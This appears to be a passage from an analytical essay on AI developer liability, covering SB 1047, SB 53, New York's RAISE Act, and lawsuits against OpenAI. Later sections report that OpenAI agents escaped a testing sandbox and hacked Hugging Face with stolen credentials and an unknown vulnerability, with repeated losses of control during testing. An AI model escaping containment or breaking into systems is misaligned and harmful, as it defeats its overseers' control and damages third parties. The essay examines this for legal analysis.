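Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, published a long commentary, *Guide to SB 1047*, in August. The guide contrasted reasonable care with strict liability, "where all that matters is that the harm did happen", and argued that a developer would be liable only if its own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. That describes the central duties well, but the guide did not address the fact that the text allowed a penalty for any violation that caused harm, including a breach of the shutdown duty. Its short summary also made fines depend on a critical harm, although a lesser harm or an imminent threat was enough.

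Mowshowitz thought the amendments had weakened the bill and found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for cases where harm had happened or was imminent. He still recommended passing it, mainly because developers would have to publish their safety plans and test results, which victims could then use in ordinary negligence suits.

### Who answered for cheap fine-tuning

The August amendments also added a cost threshold for fine-tuning. According to Calvin, anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would not count as a developer and have no obligations. Mowshowitz gave the usual account, that the original developer remained responsible for these cheaper modifications. The sponsors' summary supported this account by defining a "covered model derivative" as any copy or modified version of a covered model.

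The enrolled text defined a derivative differently. Under section 22602(f)(3), a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this made $10 million a minimum. A $12 million modification could be a derivative, but a $9 million one could not qualify under this clause and was also too cheap to count as a new covered model.

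Many of the modifications that worried people cost far less than that. Brookings reported that determined users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. On the literal reading, the fine-tuning clause did not cover a copy altered this way as a derivative.

This looks like a drafting mistake, because it is hard to see why a legislature would hold the original developer responsible for expensive changes by other people but not for cheap ones. The July text, as Foley & Lardner summarized it, had the same limit on operations but no minimum cost. The drafters may have copied the $10 million phrase from the final definition of a covered model, where a minimum makes sense.

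Law firms described the clause differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the $10 million minimum without comment, while Pillsbury treated any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. Covington's blog Inside Global Tech wrote that the fine-tuning had to use *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, although the enrolled text set that figure as a maximum.

The usual account got the literal definition wrong, but the mistake would probably have made little difference to an open developer's duties. The developer's protocol had to explain how it tested for the risks of later modifications, and the bill defined modifications to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the covered model itself from materially enabling a critical harm. A developer that published a model knowing that $2.50 of fine-tuning would turn it into a serious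 aid to bioterrorism would have breached that duty even if the altered copy was not a derivative.

### Objections and news reports after the amendments

The amendments did not satisfy the main opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August for a coalition, compared the bill to a law requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their engines and holding them "automatically liable" for any harm. The Chamber had made much the same charge before the amendments. The charge was still wrong, because the Attorney General had to prove a violation.

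The same alert raised a better question, which was whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer could not completely rule out its use in a weapon. It could, because reasonable care does not require anyone to eliminate a risk. But the standard requires more precaution as the possible harm grows. If a disaster would cost $50 billion, a precaution that reduces its probability by one in 10,000 is worth $5 million. A careful developer might therefore have to spend heavily to guard against very unlikely events, and two juries might disagree about how much was enough.

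In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024), the head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, made both a weak and a strong version of this complaint. The weak version was that the bill required "binding guarantees" that nobody could misuse a model, even after $10 million of modification, but its text required reasonable care. The strong version had force, as did the earlier complaints about vagueness. Brooks objected that a jury would decide what "reasonable" meant only at trial, and that this uncertainty would discourage companies from releasing open models.

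Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill. They did not allege strict liability, but they argued that the standards and tests needed to implement the bill were still underdeveloped, and they expected it to push developers away from open models.

On 27 August, before the final votes, the coalition behind the earlier letter on the limited duty exemption asked Newsom for a veto. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the coalition accepted that supporters had made several changes in good faith but complained that developers would still have to "provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm." That wording makes care a promise about the result, which is closer to the old assurance standard than to the new one. The coalition's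 main objection, that the state should punish people who misuse models instead of regulating development, did not depend on which standard the bill used.

Some news reports also left out the need for a violation. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat. Ghaffary (2024) wrote in Bloomberg that the bill required companies to "make sure" their technology did not cause major harm. Andrews wrote in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that the Attorney General could sue if a company's AI caused a catastrophic event, though the article also mentioned the change to reasonable care. A reader who saw only one of these sentences could easily have concluded that SB 1047 held developers liable for any disaster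 their models caused, however careful they had been.

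## From the veto to 2026

The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention liability. Governor Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

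That complaint was the closest the message came to the liability dispute. Newsom wrote nothing about reasonable care, the ban on releasing a dangerous model, or responsibility for other people's misuse. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". Governors don't have to list all their reasons, so opponents' warnings about liability may still have influenced the decision. But the message doesn't support the idea that he vetoed the bill because it imposed strict liability.

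### Could a care standard become strict in practice?

Even a bill that requires only reasonable care could work like strict liability if courts applied it harshly enough. Dean Ball argues along these lines in detail in a 2025 paper on private governance. Ball describes SB 1047 as a negligence law and objects to what such a law would do to the AI industry.

Ball starts by comparing AI to electricity, railroads and the telephone network, on which most other economic activity depends. American law largely shields the providers of these technologies from lawsuits over misuse. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime.

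Ball then turns to foreseeability, which normally limits a negligent defendant's liability. People can misuse a railroad in only so many ways, but everything they do involves intelligence, so Ball doubts that a court could identify a misuse that the developer of human-level AI could not have foreseen. The paper illustrates this with a world of apelike humans, one of whom finds a spring whose water gives drinkers full human intelligence and starts selling the water. Ball thinks it would be absurd to hold the seller liable for everything people did with their intelligence from then on.

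Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business's use of Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

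Ball applies the phrase "de facto strict liability" only to open models. A developer can always protect a model better by keeping its weights private, so someone suing over an open model can always name a precaution the developer didn't take.

The worry has some historical support. According to Ball, courts in the mid-twentieth century began to apply strict liability to products and also made negligence easier to prove. By the 1980s, vaccine makers, airplane manufacturers and day care providers were struggling to afford or even find insurance. A standard of care can therefore become harsher without a legislature rewriting it. It can also become milder, and Ball credits later state reforms with making tort law more predictable.

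The argument is weakest where it moves from foreseeability to liability. A plaintiff also has to show that a reasonable developer would have taken a precaution that the defendant didn't. A developer can foresee exactly how criminals might use its model and still reasonably leave out a precaution that costs more than the losses it would prevent.

The comparison with utilities is also imperfect because a power company can't tell a criminal's electricity use from anyone else's, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, as Anthropic had argued in 2024. Ball acknowledges that many of the shielded industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Their example supports replacing lawsuits with regulation, as Ball's certification scheme would partly do, but not removing both.

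The claim about open models is harder to dismiss, but under negligence law a jury would also consider the downsides of keeping the weights private, including the loss to research and competition. Ball thinks the benefits of open frontier models probably outweigh their added risks for now. A jury that agreed could find that publishing the weights was reasonable. Liability would become strict in practice if juries ignored those benefits and treated every open release as careless.

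Kierans and colleagues, who are computer scientists and philosophers rather than tort scholars, do not address Ball's paper, but their 2025 work suggests that juries would have more guidance than Ball fears. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, can already count as evidence of reasonable practice in negligence cases. They also cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that good risk management records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. Such records would help a defendant much less if courts ignored how careful it had been. They might also protect AI developers less than nuclear operators, because AI developers have less settled engineering practice to document.

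Weil, a tort scholar, had instead expected that under SB 1047 the Attorney General would struggle to prove a protocol inadequate.

Court records alone might not settle who is right, because most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, but insurance prices could help. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and still faces a 0.5% chance of a $500 million harm. An insurer that expected courts to apply a negligence rule faithfully would charge little more than the expected cost of legal defense. If it expected strict liability in practice, it would have to charge about $2.5 million more. A series of verdicts against developers that had done everything independent experts recommended beforehand would also support Ball, particularly if appeals courts upheld them.

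### What California kept in SB 53

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026. Despite Newsom's earlier objection to size thresholds, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

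These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish information about new models, report serious safety incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 dropped the duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* described the vetoed bill's safeguards as mostly a requirement to have, disclose and follow a policy. That description understated what SB 1047 required, but it fits SB 53 well.

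| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Safety plan | Had to describe precautions that met the duty of care | Developer chooses its precautions, publishes them and must follow them |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
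| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Damages for the harm | Available to the Attorney General | Not available under this law |

For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum penalty for a single first violation fell from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. A developer can owe one for missing a deadline or breaking its own published rules even if nobody is hurt, but the law does not make it pay merely because a disaster occurs. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

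In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This closely resembled SB 1047's ban and left the same doubt about whether an honest mistake could violate it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that remodeled it on SB 53 and removed the ban. The agreed penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

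AB 316, the California bill that TechNet had warned might impose strict liability, also became law and took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It does not set a standard of care, but it bars the defense that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

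In 2025, Ball wrote that few people would object to holding OpenAI liable if one of its models escaped from a secure test and began defrauding strangers online. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

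SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, apart from some cases of deception or realized catastrophe. SB 1047's broader reporting duty covered a model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which could well have included an autonomous break-in at another company.

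Anyone suing over the attack also faced the problem that no employee had carried it out. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit on the job, even if the employer was careful. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Weil says that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently for now. Without that rule, a plaintiff generally has to show that OpenAI itself was at fault. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action.

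On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating California's computer crime law. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued, as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group relied on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, according to Bot Mutiny, and section 1714.46 does not remove that requirement. The group will probably have to show what OpenAI knew, as well as what its agents did. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

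### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August. On 29 September, the day the nonprofit sued, he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted safeguards during testing, used an environment it should have known was flawed, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents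 more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's caption cites two laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It does not generally require the state to prove intent or carelessness, and in *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000) the California Supreme Court called its liability strict. But the state still has to prove a prohibited practice, not just a damaging accident. If it argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, for example, it has to show that they were likely to mislead people, though not that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

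The other law concerns public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Courts decide what is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so this theory is closer to a fault standard, though it does not always require carelessness. In a 2017 case over lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta alleges the same kind of knowledge in his complaint, accusing OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

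OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That would be a weak defense to a charge of carelessness, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. Pusateri also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had introduced since the attack.

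The suit shows that the Attorney General did not need SB 1047 to investigate a frontier developer or to sue one before a catastrophe. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 1047 would have made some violations easier to prove by requiring developers to have cybersecurity protections and follow their own safety protocols. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, which could have directly violated SB 1047 if those policies were part of its safety protocol. SB 53 similarly requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but the complaint's caption does not cite it.

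The penalties also differ. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the state would need to prove at least 8,000 violations to reach $20 million, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation in the earlier example. The state could reach that number if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

On 22 November, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on either theory.

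### Strict liability claims under existing law

Other plaintiffs have brought strict liability claims against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability among the claims, along with negligence and public nuisance. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asserts the power to bring common-law claims in the public interest, so it did not need an AI-specific statute to bring the strict liability claim.

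A private plaintiff in California took a similar approach. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) brings strict product liability claims against OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn users, and repeats both as negligence claims. These suits rely on product law that predates SB 1047 and that the bill would have left in place.

The attack on Hugging Face also revived the argument for treating AI development like blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026) made this argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, while acknowledging that the data known to have been compromised was fairly harmless, mainly answers to a test of hacking ability. "Ultrahazardous" is an older legal term for abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability. Weil had wanted courts to put frontier training in the same category.
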